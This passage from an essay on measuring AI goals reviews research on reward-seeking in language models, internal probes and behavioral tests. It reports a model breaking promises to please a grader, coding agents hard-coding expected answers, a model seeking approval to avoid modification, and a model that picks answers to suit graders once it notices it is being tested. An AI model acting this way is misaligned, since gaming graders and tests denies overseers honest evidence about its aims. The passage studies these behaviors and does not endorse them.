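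A mistaken belief can't explain these results by itself, because the researchers chose the beliefs and reversed them. They found which belief the model's choice depends on. This inference requires that the documents changed little else. They evidently changed something else, since both sets made the early model break its promise much less often than before, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. Both copies share that effect, so it can't explain the gap between them.

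Later versions might also learn better from documents, which would enlarge any existing preference for the grader. The steady results for the other parties only partly address this possibility, because a model with no preference among them would show no gap however well it had learned. The researchers examined this and several other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the rise. However, their evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks.

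The method deliberately doesn't distinguish between a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid being modified and so protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. The same question arose about engines and material, but a language model has no readable terminal score to consult. The difference would matter if the grader lost its power over the model, because only the first kind of model would still have a reason to please it.

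Some evidence from inside newer models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 represents easily cheated training environments differently from others. Steering the model's activations against its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered the reward it earned. This steering tests whether the representation causes the behavior, which the single-layer edits in the grid study failed to do.

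### Whether anyone can measure a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that neither behavior nor internal probes can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticize a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that its choices can be predicted by assuming it optimizes for that goal.

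One thought experiment places a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that wants some looks just like one that wanders at random. Leela's aimless moves in won endgames are similarly hard for an observer to interpret, because all of them kept the win. Someone with the code can still identify the objective, because the score for winning remains in the code even when no available move affects it.

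Their next objection is that a goal can always be specified in more detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just a full stomach, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a wide margin. Each new qualification creates another candidate goal, and no experiment can rule out all of them. For an engine, a reader can often settle such details from the code without watching a game. AlphaGo's reward formula ignored the margin of victory, while KataGo's utility formula includes it. For a language model, an experimenter can only vary the details that seem important, as Højmark and colleagues did with the grader's preferences.

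A third difficulty is that agents may respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to predict what the other expects it to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large. Minimax avoids this problem in chess by making a fixed assumption about the opponent, which can be wrong but is explicit. Agents that deal with people and other agents have no equally simple rule.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue against internal probes because different systems can pursue the same goal by different means, so a probe that works on one system may fail on the next. In chess, for example, a probe trained on engines that maximize their scores would misread an engine that scores a win as -1 and minimizes. A person would avoid this error by tracing how the engine uses the score to choose its move.

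To support the point, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and tested whether a classifier could tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, even though the weights determine everything such a network does. If the tasks call for different answers to the same inputs, running the network on those inputs would reveal which task it had learned. The weights therefore contained the information, but the classifier could not extract it. So a probe's failure to find information is not reliable evidence that the information is absent.

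Their remaining objection, that a goal can depend on facts outside the system, applies fully to readable code. For example, a mouse may be looking for something yellow, and this counts as a search for cheese only because of its surroundings. KataGo's losing pass raised the same difficulty, because a reader cannot learn from the program which rules its users have in mind.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes the fit between a system and the model an observer has chosen for it. The measurement may still be worth making, because once the observer has chosen a model, how well it fits is a factual question. People who disagree about whether o3 wanted reward can agree that swapping the documents changed its rate of broken promises from 87 to 9 per cent. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions.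 They would prefer to watch agents interact in realistic simulations, but they admit that a simulation may not stay realistic for long because people keep changing how they use these agents.

### The case for behavioral tests

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, also want researchers to study what agents do, but for a different reason. They object that most evaluations record only whether an agent succeeded. For example, two coding agents may pass every test of a repaired program, one by fixing the fault and the other by hard-coding the expected answers. In their terms, a score M fails to identify a property φ if two agents can have the same M and different φ. A behavioral test is an additional measure, taken from the agents' actions, that differs whenever φ does.

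One such test is to change an agent's surroundings and see how it responds. In earlier work, Cherep and other researchers built a system that intercepts web pages and changes the prices, ratings or prompts that a shopping agent sees. The agents they tested reacted far more strongly to all of these changes than human shoppers did. A count of completed purchases would not have shown this difference.

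KataGo's trouble with loops supports the view that even a fully readable engine needs behavioral tests to reveal its false beliefs. Neither its record against strong players nor its code showed any sign of the weakness that an adversary exposed.

Behavioral experiments are less well suited to finding aims. If φ is the agent's objective, the definition requires a measure of the agent's actions that differs whenever the objective does. In some cases, such as the material bonus, no such measure exists. Cherep and colleagues regard work on internal mechanisms as a complement to their own, and these cases need it. The experiment on o3 falls between the two approaches because it measured only behavior but depended on first changing the model's beliefs.

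Unlike ordinary chess engines such as Stockfish, a language model can choose differently because somebody is testing it. When Højmark and colleagues stated the rival preferences openly in a prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that choice. Anyone who scored only its answer would have concluded that it put users first.
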